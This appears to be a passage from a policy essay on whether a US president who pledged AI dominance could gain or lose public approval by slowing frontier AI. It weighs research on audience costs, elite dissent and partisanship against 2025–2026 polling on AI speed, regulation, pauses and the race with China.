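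An AI limit might also require concessions to win support. Officials who worry about China could accept a cap on commercial systems in exchange for more spending on military ones, which would make the real slowdown smaller than the announced one. A president might try to avoid such concessions by acting without Congress. Kreps, Saunders and Schultz (2018), in *No, Trump can’t count on a hawk’s advantage in making peace*, note that Obama did this with the Iran nuclear deal, which left his successor free to abandon it.

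One weakness of the comparison with arms control, which Kreps and colleagues recognise, is that few interest groups care about missile limits. On an issue such as trade, lobbyists also inform Congress, so the president has less of an information advantage and must offer concessions to more people. AI looks more like trade in this respect, because the companies that build the systems often know more about them than the government does.

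### Does party loyalty protect a president?

Even a president with very loyal supporters may need to bargain like this. *Is There a Trump Effect?* (Evers, Fisher and Schaaf, 2019) tested a milder version of Donald Trump's claim that he could shoot somebody on Fifth Avenue without losing voters. In the experiment, run during the transition after the 2016 election, a leader made a threat and then backed down. The leader was Trump, Obama or simply "The President". Republicans and Democrats imposed equal audience costs on Trump.

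Both Trump and Obama also reduced the audience cost by saying that backing down was in America's interest, and even Democrats who doubted Trump's credibility accepted this explanation from him. Trager and Vavreck had found that a similar explanation made no difference. A president who slows down AI may therefore need less new information to justify the decision than their result suggested, although it is unclear why the two experiments disagree.

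A president's own party can impose the same audience cost as his opponents and still approve of him far more. If a retreat lowers his approval from 80% to 65% in his own party and from 25% to 10% among his opponents, the audience cost is 15 points in both groups. The loss among his own voters probably matters more, since most of his opponents were never going to vote for him. Even so, a supporter who disapproves of one decision may still prefer him to the other party's candidate.

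Other evidence gives more support to the belief that partisanship protects leaders. Sarah Croco and Jared McDonald reported in the *Washington Post* in 2017 that Trump's supporters did not care about his reversal on Syria, where he ordered air strikes after years of arguing against them. But that reversal was towards force, and Levy and colleagues found that people punish leaders less for breaking a promise to stay out than for dropping a threat, so the Syria case may be weak evidence about how voters treat a president who retreats. Trager and Vavreck found that partisan cues strongly affected what presidents stood to gain or lose in a crisis. This is compatible with Evers and colleagues' result if voters of both parties dislike a retreat by default but are influenced by what politicians say about it.

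The experiment also predates Trump's presidency. It suggests that party loyalty may not protect a president who breaks an AI pledge, but it can't show how his supporters would react after years of defending his decisions.

### Insiders as the first audience

In *The Insiders' Game* (2024), Elizabeth Saunders, who co-wrote *The Ratification Premium*, argues that elites, not the public, are the main constraint on American decisions about war. These elites are the people, other than voters, whose support a leader needs in order to govern. Saunders concentrates on advisers, legislators and military leaders. They follow foreign policy closely and often disagree with voters, so presidents bargain with them first. This bargaining can lead a president into a war the public opposes, or out of one it supports.

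Insiders can obstruct a policy directly, for example by voting against a treaty, and they can also complain in public. Most voters don't study foreign policy, but they can notice when people who do are unhappy. For dissent to hurt a president in this way, insiders must speak out, the media must report it, and voters must think less of the president as a result.

The evidence that presidents fear the first step is good. Before the 1972 Moscow summit, Nixon told an aide to approach individual senators and opinion makers on the right, try to mute their criticism, and stress that the military fully supported the policy. He said this in private, so he wasn't just posturing. Malis (2023), in *Foreign Policy Appointments*, uses a formal model to explain how even officials whom a leader can dismiss may have influence, because they shape what the leader knows and can warn voters. Malis quotes Corker,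 the senator who had endorsed Obama's treaty in 2010, as saying that three of Trump's senior officials "help separate our country from chaos". Anyone who believed him would have been alarmed if one of the three had resigned in protest.

The second step looks weaker. Potter and Baum argue that audience costs depend on independent media, but such media don't guarantee that people take notice. New START went through months of hearings and open quarrels in the Senate. In December 2010, just before the vote, the Pew Research Center found that a majority of Americans supported the treaty and that 83% had heard little or nothing about it. Insiders extracted $85 billion from Obama while most of the public paid little attention. That fits Saunders's view of who constrains presidents, but it suggests that insiders with a vote can do so without alerting the public.

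The third step has some experimental support. In Levy and colleagues' follow-up survey, people punished a retreat less when they read that military experts agreed with it. Expert dissent might not have an equal and opposite effect, though. Matthew Baum and Tim Groeling (2010) studied news coverage and opinion polls from the Iraq war and argued that elites have the most influence early in a conflict, when people have little else to go on. Later, people can judge for themselves from events. A new AI limit would begin in that early phase and might stay there for a long time, because people cannot observe a disaster that the limit prevented.

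### Voters who judge for themselves

Joshua Kertzer and Thomas Zeitzoff think that theories of this kind underrate the public. In *A Bottom-Up Theory of Public Opinion about Foreign Policy* (2017), they argue that people have principles even when they lack information about the world, and that people also learn from one another. In their five survey experiments, cues from social peers affected opinion at least as strongly as cues from political elites.

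This is a serious objection to the view that voters simply repeat what elites tell them. It is a weaker objection to Saunders's argument, because a senator can block a treaty whether or not voters listen to senators. Elite and peer cues are also harder to separate outside a survey. A researcher running an experiment decides what respondents learn about their peers, but in ordinary life a colleague's opinion of an AI limit may come from a general the colleague saw on television, and the general's willingness to speak may depend on what the public already thinks.

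### An AI limit that security officials oppose

None of this research concerns AI, so the predictions here are inferences. Suppose a president who promised dominance signs a one-year limit on training the most capable systems, and senior security officials object.

In Saunders's account, officials who oppose a limit can cause trouble before the president signs it. The president tries to win their support with concessions, and may drop the limit if they demand too much, even if most voters want it. If the president signs anyway, approval should hold up until the officials go public and the media report what they say. In the invented figures used earlier, the president was four points more popular after retreating from the pledge than after carrying on with it. Dissent that lowered the retreating president's approval by five points would reverse that.

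Who objects should also matter. Voters expect hawks to dislike a limit, so they learn little from a hawk's opposition about whether the limit is dangerous. Opposition from an adviser who has long favoured strict AI rules would worry them much more. For the same reason, a hawk's endorsement should be unusually valuable if voters know the person is a hawk.

If Kertzer and Zeitzoff are closer to the truth, approval should depend more on what people already think about AI and on what they believe their friends and colleagues think. A president could then answer the officials by publicising polls that show support for the limit. But if people hear from friends and colleagues that the limit is a surrender to China, an endorsement from the Joint Chiefs might not help much.

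If approval fell right after the announcement, before any official had commented, that would suggest that voters had judged the limit for themselves. A fall that followed the first public criticism would fit Saunders better. If approval never fell, it would be hard to tell whether voters liked the limit or the president had given the officials something in return for their silence.

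## American polls on the speed of AI, regulation and pauses

In late September 2026 the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, asked 2,140 American adults about the pace of AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States and 8% thought too slowly. The share who said too quickly was 76% among Democrats and 54% among Republicans.

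Whether AI is moving too fast, whether the government should regulate it, and whether development should pause are separate questions. Someone can think AI is moving too fast and want only help for workers who lose their jobs to it, while someone else can want safety tests for the most powerful systems without wanting anyone to stop building them. The polls therefore don't show that nearly two-thirds of Americans would back a president who slowed AI down. The question about a pause is the most direct measure of support for slowing AI, but the answers to it depend most on the wording.

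None of these polls measures P, the gain from restraint without a pledge. But a president is unlikely to gain from a policy that most people reject, so the polls help narrow down which kinds of restraint could produce a reverse audience cost.

### Is AI moving too fast?

Other pollsters get similar majorities. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports a February survey in which 63% said AI was advancing too quickly, 19% said the pace was about right and 2% said it was too slow. Six in ten registered voters said "too quickly" in Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*, although Fox asked about the use of AI, not its development. The highest figure is 71%, from an Economist/YouGov poll reported in Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026).

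The AP-NORC and Pew results look almost identical, but 16% of Pew's respondents said they weren't sure, while AP-NORC's figures leave almost no room for undecided people. Among Pew respondents who gave an opinion, 75% said AI was moving too quickly. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), which carries the Associated Press's story, gives 27% for "about right" in the AP-NORC poll, eight points more than in Pew's. Perhaps people without a view choose the middle answer when they can't easily say they're unsure. Either way, the two polls can't show that opinion held steady between February and September, when leaders of AI companies were calling for a slowdown.

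Questions that pollsters have repeated in the same form are better for that purpose. According to the Pew Research Center (2026), 52% of adults in June 2026 were more concerned than excited about the increased use of AI, and 9% were more excited than concerned. The share more concerned than excited was 38% in December 2022, just after the release of ChatGPT. It reached 52% by the following summer and has stayed within two points of that since.

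Gallup's results have changed more. Semafor reports that nearly four in ten adults told Gallup this year that AI does more harm than good, up from 31% in 2025, after two years of improving attitudes. Gallup (2026) also found that the share who trust businesses to use AI responsibly had fallen from 31% to 27%. But Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 53% expect AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, barely different from March. Americans are clearly pessimistic about AI, but pollsters differ on whether they are becoming more so.

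Americans have not become more positive about AI as more of them have used it. An earlier Quinnipiac University Poll survey (2026) found that the share who said they had never used AI tools fell from 33% to 27% in the year to March 2026.

Much of the worry is about jobs. In Pew's June survey, 71% expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten wanted the government to give high priority to keeping AI under human control, and about as many wanted the same for protecting workers. A president could respond to fears about jobs with retraining or income support and leave frontier AI alone. A cap on frontier AI would therefore please fewer people than the 64% who say AI is moving "too fast."

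### Should the government regulate it?

The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked the most straightforward question. Its *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 1,320 adults between 16 June and 19 July on whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. Of these, 68% said too little, 22% about the right amount and 8% too much. The share saying too little had been 65% in February and March, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

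In the spring survey, described in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026), 43% of those who expected AI to have a very positive impact on the country said the government had done too little. Dislike of AI is therefore not the only reason people give this answer.

Specific safety rules have even more support. Quinnipiac found 86% in favour of making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", with 9% opposed. *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (Verasight, 2026), a survey of 1,690 adults, found that 89% wanted companies to publish their safety-test results and 89% wanted independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment. In the same survey, 80% would let the federal government block a risky system, which is close to support for restraint, though applied to individual systems.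 In May, 77% of registered voters told Fox News that it was extremely or very urgent for the government to address AI regulation (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*).

A poll by Demand Progress, a progressive advocacy group, found that 79% of voters wanted companies to prove their systems safe before release, but only 57% wanted more government oversight even if it meant slower progress (*Multiple Polls Show Americans Support Government AI Rules*, 2025). I doubt that the mention of slower progress explains most of that 22-point gap, because Quinnipiac mentioned the same drawback and found 86% support, and Gallup found in 2025 that Americans preferred to keep safety and security rules even if development slowed.

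The word "government" may matter more. Fox News found that 63% of voters lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, a figure that has hardly changed since 2023. Some people who want safe AI may not want federal officials in charge of making it safe. To find out, a pollster would have to change one phrase in the question at a time.

The partisan gap varies between polls. Democrats and Republicans were 22 points apart on AP-NORC's question about speed and in Annenberg's summer survey, where 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans said the government had done too little. But *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a report by the AI Policy Institute, which polls on advanced AI, describes partisan differences as negligible. It found that 82% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans preferred mandatory standards to no regulation.

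Both results could be right. Annenberg asked people to judge the record of a Republican president's government, which some Republicans may have defended out of loyalty. The AI Policy Institute asked about rules that could come from either party. If loyalty explains the difference, a Republican president who proposed a limit on AI might persuade his own voters more easily than we would expect from Annenberg's figures.

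Those figures are also less precise for Republicans than for the public as a whole. Annenberg interviewed 515 Republicans in the summer, so the margin of error was about 5.5 points. The summer figure of 58% is a narrow majority, but the spring figure of 53% was too close to half to show whether a majority existed.

### Should development pause?

Three polls that asked people simply whether they supported a pause got about two-thirds in favour.

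The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that has campaigned for a pause since 2023, published the first of these polls. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) surveyed 2,000 adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025 and found that just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers prove that advanced AI is safe. On a separate question about superhuman AI, 64% thought either that nobody should ever develop it (30%) or that it should be allowed only after someone had confirmed that it was controllable and safe.

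Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* reports a poll of 1,509 adults from the summer of 2025. The question began "Some experts have proposed a temporary pause", and described a pause on systems that can outperform humans at most tasks until stronger regulations were in place. The pause was favoured by 67%, though only 36% favoured it strongly, while 16% opposed it and 17% weren't sure.

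In September 2026, Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. The bill would pause advanced AI until a federal regulator had set safety rules, and permanently ban superintelligent AI, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, published by Sanders' office. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reports that 68% of respondents supported the bill, including 63% of Republicans, and 25% opposed it. Respondents who liked only one of the two measures had to judge them together.

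The 68% is harder to interpret because sources define superintelligence differently. Common Dreams describes systems that can surpass human cognition and resist attempts to shut them down. But *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, also includes any system that matches human cognitive abilities across a broad range of tasks. Many people might ban a machine that nobody can switch off but allow one that only matches a person at many kinds of office work.

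Support in these polls differs little between a temporary pause and a package that includes a permanent ban. If people were weighing the details, the package should be noticeably less popular. Many respondents may be answering a vaguer question, such as whether anyone should be more careful with AI. The samples and dates differ, so this is only a suspicion.

Support for stopping falls sharply when people can choose something milder. When Quinnipiac offered four options for what American AI companies should do, 30% of respondents chose stopping work on powerful systems "until their safety can be evaluated" and 47% chose slowing down. The remaining 23% chose one of the other two options or didn't answer. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, likewise found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

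Quinnipiac's first two figures add up to 77% for slowing or stopping, 13 points more than the share who told AP-NORC in the same month that AI was moving too fast. Part of the gap may come from people who don't mind the current speed but find it hard to reject an option that promises a safety check.

On 10 and 11 June 2026, the AI Policy Institute surveyed 1,007 likely voters using forced-choice questions, which make people pick between two options, each with a drawback. One option was mandatory standards requiring companies to build in safeguards against extreme risks such as bioweapons and AI that evades human control. Another was no regulation, with users responsible for anything illegal they did. The third was a ban on systems more powerful than today's.

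| Choice offered | First option, % | Second option, % | Not sure, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78 | 8 | 14 |
| Mandatory standards or a ban | 66 | 21 | 13 |
| A ban or no regulation | 63 | 17 | 20 |

The institute misleadingly calls the ban "outright". It also says the ban was explicitly temporary and would last until research proved the systems safe, which most other pollsters would call a pause.

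This helps explain the three polls with two-thirds in favour. Someone who has to say yes or no to a pause will naturally compare it with doing nothing. When the institute asked voters to choose between a pause and no regulation, 63% chose the pause, close to the other results. When the alternative was standards, only 21% chose the same kind of pause. If the same voters answered both questions, at least 42% of them (63 − 21) preferred a pause to no regulation but did not choose it over standards.

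Opinion on local data centres followed the same pattern. 57% would have banned a local data centre when the alternative was one with no AI-specific rules. When the alternative came with safety requirements and job protections, 38% would have banned it and 47% would have let it go ahead.

The survey also found that 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they control it. "Smarter than humans" is a higher bar than "more powerful than today's", so the questions aren't equivalent. Even so, a campaigner could use the survey to report 82%, 63% or 21% support for holding back AI until it is safe.

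None of these questions mentioned losing the lead to China. Fox News did mention it in a different question, and eight in ten voters still preferred careful development to a rapid advance (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*).

### How far to trust the answers

Advocacy groups paid for several of these polls, but the results seem less skewed than one might fear. The AI Policy Institute found 59% to 78% support for safety rules across eight questions, lower than Quinnipiac's 86% and Verasight's 89%. Verasight, which paid for its own poll on a pause, found slightly more support than the Future of Life Institute did. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, 56% were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 52% in Pew's.

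Sponsors can have more influence through the questions they choose. Demand Progress' *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025) asked whether AI could soon be dangerous, "for instance by developing biological, chemical, radioactive and/or nuclear weapons or blackmailing users". The published results list this question just before the one about proving that systems are safe. If people heard them in that order, many were thinking about nuclear weapons when they answered the second.

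The AI Policy Institute's wording also helps the option it favours. The option for standards mentions bioweapons and loss of control, while the option for no regulation leaves everything to the user, which few opponents of new AI laws would accept as a fair account of their view. The 78% to 8% result therefore overstates the lead of standards over no regulation. The wording matters less when respondents choose between standards and a ban, since both options restrict AI.

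A separate worry is how pollsters recruit respondents. AP-NORC, Annenberg and Pew use probability panels, whose members are selected at random. The AI Policy Institute uses opt-in panels, whose members volunteer, and weights the results to resemble the electorate. It says that YouGov repeated some of its questions in 2023 and got similar answers. But YouGov (2026) also uses an opt-in panel, so the comparison can't reveal a bias that volunteers share. It is more reassuring that the institute's results match those of probability polls on general questions.

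The polls disagree about age. The AI Policy Institute found that concern about AI rose from 41% among voters under 35 to 73% among those aged 65 and over. In Annenberg's summer survey, however, 47% of people under 30 expected AI to have a negative impact on the country, compared with 30% of those 65 and over, and AP-NORC also found young people more worried. Opt-in panels may not explain the disagreement, because Fox News also reported that older voters were more likely to say AI was moving too fast. I wouldn't rely much on any claim that either older or younger people are more likely to want AI slowed.

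Agreement bias, the tendency to agree with whatever statement a pollster presents, probably affects the highest numbers. YouGov (2026) showed Americans five statements about AI, some supportive and some critical, and majorities agreed with most of them. The AI Policy Institute's three agree-or-disagree questions all got at least 82% agreement, a higher figure than for any of its questions in other formats.

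Something similar happened in Bryson Gillette's survey, where people could support several approaches at once. Among people who work in AI or machine learning, 52% supported unrestricted development. At least as many supported heavily regulated development, the group's most popular approach, so some must have supported both.

Many respondents also know little about AI. Bryson Gillette tested people on what AI can already do and found that 72% of high scorers would prohibit superhuman AI or require proof of control first, compared with 49% of low scorers. The quiz gave marks for knowing that AI can deceive people and act to prevent its own shutdown, so a high score partly measured how alarming someone already thought AI was, and the gap may not mean that learning about AI makes people more cautious. People who rated their own knowledge as advanced or expert tended to be more relaxed about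 AI development.

The answers aren't random, even though respondents know little about AI. Annenberg interviewed 1,241 people in both spring and summer, and their views of AI's future impact correlated at 0.64 between the two surveys, where 1 would mean perfect consistency. How often they used AI correlated at almost the same level, 0.66. But opinion can shift quickly on a topic that gets attention. Opposition to new data centres nearby rose from 49% to 61% over those four months.

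### Trump, the parties and the president's reasons

In the AP-NORC poll, 31% of adults approved of how Donald Trump was handling AI, and 67% disapproved, according to Fortune. By then, Trump had argued against slowing AI down because he thought China would gain. Tech Oversight Project's *National Tracking Poll #2512120* (2026), which surveyed 1,800 registered voters in December 2025, had similar results. Of those voters, 36% trusted the Trump administration a great deal or a fair amount to regulate AI in a way that protects the public, and 39% did not trust it at all.

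These ratings don't show that voters are punishing Trump for pressing ahead with AI, because many people who dislike him would disapprove of any AI policy he chose. Annenberg found that 73% of Democrats thought Kamala Harris, his opponent in 2024, would have done better on AI regulation, compared with 8% of Republicans. That 65-point gap is large, though it was the smallest of the eight issues tested. A fairer test would compare each respondent's rating of Trump on AI with their overall rating of him, to see whether AI lowers their opinion of him or their AI rating reflects the opinion they already had.

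Neither party has much of an advantage on AI. AP-NORC found that 23% trusted the Democrats more on the issue, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. Matthew Levendusky of Annenberg, who helped run the experiment on presidents who give a reason for backing down, thinks either party could gain by convincing the public that it has the right approach.

Distrust could also make a slowdown harder to justify to voters. A president who cites an alarming safety test needs people to believe it, and 39% of the public trusts neither party on AI. Even Democrats accepted Trump's explanation in the experiment that named him, but he had no record in office at the time.

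### Which limits have a majority

Mandatory safety testing and standards have majority support in both parties and under every wording these pollsters tried. Large majorities also accept that safety rules may slow development. A general slowdown is popular too, but "slow down" could mean a longer safety review, a cap on computing power, or something in between. People might like some versions much less than others.

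Support for a pause depends on the alternative. Many more people choose a pause than no regulation, but far fewer choose it than mandatory standards. A permanent ban on the most advanced AI has the weakest support. Only 30% told Bryson Gillette that nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, and the 68% support for the Sanders and Casar bill was for a temporary pause as well as a permanent ban.

Mandatory standards offer a president who has promised dominance a way to avoid choosing between breaking the pledge and defying the public. They are popular and don't obviously break a promise to lead, as long as American companies keep building the best systems. The more seriously voters take those standards, the less a president gains by pausing. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, a pause was 46 points ahead of no regulation but 45 points behind standards. A president is therefore most likely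 to face a reverse audience cost after rejecting both standards and a pause, and least likely to face one after adopting standards and letting development continue.

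## Polls and experiments in which restraint means losing the lead to China

Most poll questions about AI safety don't mention China. Someone who tells a pollster that AI companies should slow down may assume that American companies would still stay ahead. But a president who tried to slow them down would soon hear that he was handing the lead to China, an argument President Trump has already made. For a leader who has promised to win, it matters whether the public would still support restraint after hearing that argument.

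Pollsters describe the downside of caution in very different ways. Some mention only slower development, while others say that China might take the lead. Support for caution ranges from about 80% with the mildest wording to 50% with one of the harshest.

### How much do Americans care about leading?

In spring 2025 the research organisation RAND asked 2,000 adults to rate the importance of American leadership in AI, from 0 (unimportant) to 10 (critical to the national interest). RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 72% chose 6 or higher and 37% chose 10. Asked how worried they were about China becoming the leader, 72% again chose 6 or higher and 38% chose 10.

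RAND concludes that the public shares the White House's view of AI as a race the country must win. The question doesn't support so strong a conclusion, because respondents didn't have to choose between leadership and other goals, and a person could give leadership a 9 and safety a 10.

Enthusiasm for leading in AI looks weaker in Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race*, a survey of 3,488 adults in June 2026. In that survey, 43% said it was extremely or very important for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI, 34% said it was somewhat important, and 22% said it was not too important or not important at all.

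Pew asked respondents to choose a verbal label and RAND asked for a number on a scale, so the difference between 72% and 43% a year later isn't reliable evidence of a decline. Nobody knows which number on RAND's scale means "very important", and the trend depends on how the two scales are matched.

| Scores on RAND's scale, 2025 | % | Answer on Pew Research Center's scale, 2026 | % | Apparent change, points |
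|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 only | 37 | Extremely or very important | 43 | +6 |
| 8 or higher | 56 | Extremely or very important | 43 | −13 |
| 6 or higher | 72 | At least somewhat important | 77 | +5 |

RAND asked about the use of AI as well as its development, so even if the scales matched perfectly, the results wouldn't show whether attachment to leadership in AI had risen, fallen or stayed the same.

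Differences between groups within each survey are more reliable. Pew Research Center found that 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats called leadership extremely or very important. If voting follows the same pattern, a Republican president who gave up the lead would mostly disappoint his own party's voters, and a Democratic president would face less risk from hers. However, some Republicans may value leadership because Trump keeps promising it, and they might follow him if he changed his mind.

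Age matters even more. Only 26% of adults under 30 gave one of the top two answers, compared with 56% of those aged 65 and over. RAND also found that ratings tended to rise with age. Older Americans vote at higher rates, so the electorate probably cares more about the lead than the adult population as a whole does.

RAND found that people who called themselves more familiar with AI rated American leadership in it as more important, even after allowing for sex, education and age, but were no more worried about China leading. RAND takes this to mean that many people want leadership for the opportunities the technology offers. If so, an agreement that slowed China as well would do little to reassure them, because they would still have to wait for the technology.

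Many Americans also doubt that the United States leads China in AI. In Pew Research Center's survey, 36% thought China was more advanced in developing AI and 12% thought the United States was, while 18% called the two about equal and 33% weren't sure. In both parties, more people named China than the United States, though the gap was wider among Democrats (43% to 9%) than Republicans (30% to 17%).

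People who think China is already ahead can hardly blame a slowdown for losing the lead, and they may never have believed a pledge of dominance. Or they may be more anxious to catch up. A pollster could find out which reaction is more common by comparing support for a pause between people who think China leads and people who think the United States does.

### Safety rules at the price of speed

Gallup's 2025 survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with technological competition, asked whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. The question did not mention a rival. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 80% said yes, 9% preferred the fastest possible development even with fewer rules, and 11% were unsure. Among Republicans, 79% wanted to keep the rules.

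In the same survey, 79% said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, so at least 59% of respondents (80 + 79 − 100) must have wanted both the rules and the lead. They didn't have to choose between the two, because the question about rules didn't mention that the country might lose its lead if development slowed. The question also favored caution slightly by asking about maintaining rules, which made caution sound like the status quo, and it didn't specify which rules.

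The Fox News poll of December 2025, in which eight in ten voters preferred careful development, did mention China. Balara describes a choice between managing potential risks and advancing rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China. The pollster stated the advantage of each option but left voters to infer that careful development might mean falling behind.

Some surveys only compare how many people care about each goal. Jones (2026), in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, describes a poll for the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition that includes actors, musicians and writers whose work AI threatens. More people supported AI safeguards and copyright protection than thought it important for America to lead China in technology. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report a similar order in the AP-NORC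 poll of September 2026. Slightly under half of adults thought it highly important for the government to compete with China, far fewer than wanted the government to keep AI under human control.

That makes it hard to argue that beating China is the public's main concern about AI. But people who care a great deal about both goals are counted in both totals, and neither poll shows which goal they would give up.

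In April 2026, the polling firm Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters whether they wanted stricter AI rules even if those rules could cede the American lead to China. Swartz reports in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* that a majority did, and that more Republicans supported stricter rules than opposed them. This is unusually direct evidence that people can support regulation even when the question raises that risk. The article gives no percentages, so we don't know how large the majority was.

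A year earlier, Change Research had asked 2,299 voters about stricter rules that made American companies less competitive globally, and a majority in every party chose the rules. Swartz treats the two surveys as consistent, and for voters as a whole they are. Among Republicans, though, the later survey found only more support than opposition, which is a weaker result than a majority. Naming China or a year of Trump's arguments may have put some of them off. It is also possible that the 2025 majority was slim and Republican opinion hardly changed.

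### What changes when China comes up

To measure the effect of mentioning China, a pollster has to ask the same question with and without it. The America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling project, did roughly this in 2024. It asked people whether they preferred policies that limit or allow rapid AI development in the United States, then asked again after they had considered the threat of China becoming the world leader.

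| Preferred policy, % | Before considering China | After considering China |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on AI development | 66 | 50 |
| Development as fast as possible | 19 | 33 |
| Neither or unsure (remainder) | 15 | 17 |

Support for the fastest development rose by 14 points. Limits remained more popular, but their lead fell from 47 points to 17. The America's New Majority Project reported that, on a separate question, 43% of Americans but only 23% of Generation Z said that the Chinese Communist Party leading the world in AI was a greater risk to American safety than rapid development at home.

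Because the same people answered both times, differences between samples can't explain the shift. But no comparison group answered twice without hearing about China, and some people may have changed their answer because the pollster seemed to expect it. Respondents also heard only one side. In a real debate over an AI limit, supporters would describe accidents and rogue systems while opponents described Chinese dominance. But opponents would also have months to make their point, rather than the few minutes a survey takes.

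A drop of this kind could matter even if most people still wanted limits. In the invented example used earlier, restraint gained the president 12 points (P) and breaking the pledge lost 8. If mentioning China shrank P in the same proportion as it shrank the lead for limits, P would be about 4 points. Retreating would then leave the president about 4 points less popular than carrying on, so the pledge would bind. A policy poll can't show that approval would move in proportion, but it does suggest that a majority could favor limits while the ordinary audience cost was still large enough to deter a president from imposing them.

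Another poll from 2024 looks more favourable to restraint, mostly because of its wording. The AI Policy Institute interviewed 1,040 Americans in late June, and TIME reported that 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans preferred a careful, controlled approach over moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. The question presented the careful approach as a way to keep dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries, and left out the possibility that caution would help those adversaries.

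The same poll found that 50% wanted the United States to use its advantage to prevent any country from building a powerful AI system, while 23% wanted it to build such a system as fast as possible and gain a decisive advantage over China. Both options assume that America is ahead, and the first also assumes that it can stop every other country, so voters who chose the first were not accepting a Chinese lead. The institute's director, Daniel Colson, told TIME that people did not see stopping AI as an option but also thought it risky to give the industry free rein.

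### Zhang and Dafoe's arms-race experiment

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe tested arguments about a race directly in *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, published in 2019. Everyone in their survey experiment read that an AI arms race was beginning, with the United States and China investing billions of dollars in systems for surveillance, autonomous weapons and other uses. One randomly chosen group read nothing more. Each of the others read a short news article with one of three messages:

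- The United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China, with a quotation from a senior official of the National Security Council.
- The race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quotation from Elon Musk.
- The race could increase that risk, and AI should serve all of humanity, with a quotation from the physicist Stephen Hawking.

Respondents then gave their views on two policies. One was to invest more in military AI so as not to fall behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was to work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some American advantages. Cooperation could include joint research or common safety standards.

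On average, people weakly agreed with both cooperation and more military investment. Those who wanted to cooperate were hardly less likely than others to want more military investment (the correlation was −0.05). The article about staying ahead of China did little to change either answer. Of the three, only Musk's warning about war had much effect. It reduced agreement with military investment by 27%, and people who read it were more likely to see the two policies as alternatives.

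This seems to contradict the shift that the America's New Majority Project found, but the two results are consistent if the first mention of a race causes most of the shift. Zhang and Dafoe told even their comparison group that a race with China was under way, so their experiment measures what a further argument adds once people are already thinking about China. The nationalist article added very little. Many Americans have now heard of the race from the president, so repeating the argument might move fewer of them than it did in 2024.

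It is harder to say why the warning about war worked and Hawking's version, with much the same warning, didn't. The quotation, the appeal to humanity or chance may explain the difference. The experiment also concerned military spending and the danger of war, so an argument about losing control of commercial AI systems might have a quite different effect.

The near-zero correlation is more useful for interpreting today's polls. Many people endorse both winning and cooperating because nothing has made them notice a conflict. Gallup's respondents, most of whom wanted both the rules and the lead, seem to be in the same position. A president who announced an AI limit would make the conflict obvious, and polls taken beforehand can't show how those people would resolve it. In Zhang and Dafoe's experiment, those who came to see a conflict after reading about war leaned towards cooperation, but they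 had just read an argument for it.

### Would voters prefer restraint that others share?

Voters should find a limit easier to accept if it also applied to China, since it would threaten the US lead less. But survey questions about international limits differ so much in what they propose that Republicans can appear enthusiastic or sceptical, depending on the question.

| Proposal | Republicans in favour, % | Republicans against, % |
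|---|---|---|
| Trump negotiates an AI agreement with China on American terms (ARI, May 2026) | 77 | 9 |
| A treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons (University of Maryland) | 75 | Not given |
| Shared safety standards with other countries (AI Policy Institute, June 2026) | 49 | 33 |
| Coordinating regulation with other countries instead of acting independently (Balara, May 2026) | About 40 | About 60 |

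The highest figure, 77% support, comes from ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), a survey of 750 Republican voters for Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. Respondents were told that Trump could "force them to agree to American rules", stop terrorists using AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons, keep AI from controlling nuclear weapons, and ensure that America set the global standard. Even with these benefits listed, 9% were opposed. Nothing in the question would slow down an American company, so the 77% does not represent support for mutual restraint.

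ARI's findings show that many Republicans don't object in principle to an AI deal with China. A president who presented an agreement as a victory could claim to be keeping his pledge, which would reduce the audience cost. Mattes and Weeks's research on hawks suggests that Trump would be better placed than most to do this. ARI didn't test the same agreement with another president or in more neutral language, so Trump's name, the promise of American rules and the list of benefits may each have increased support.

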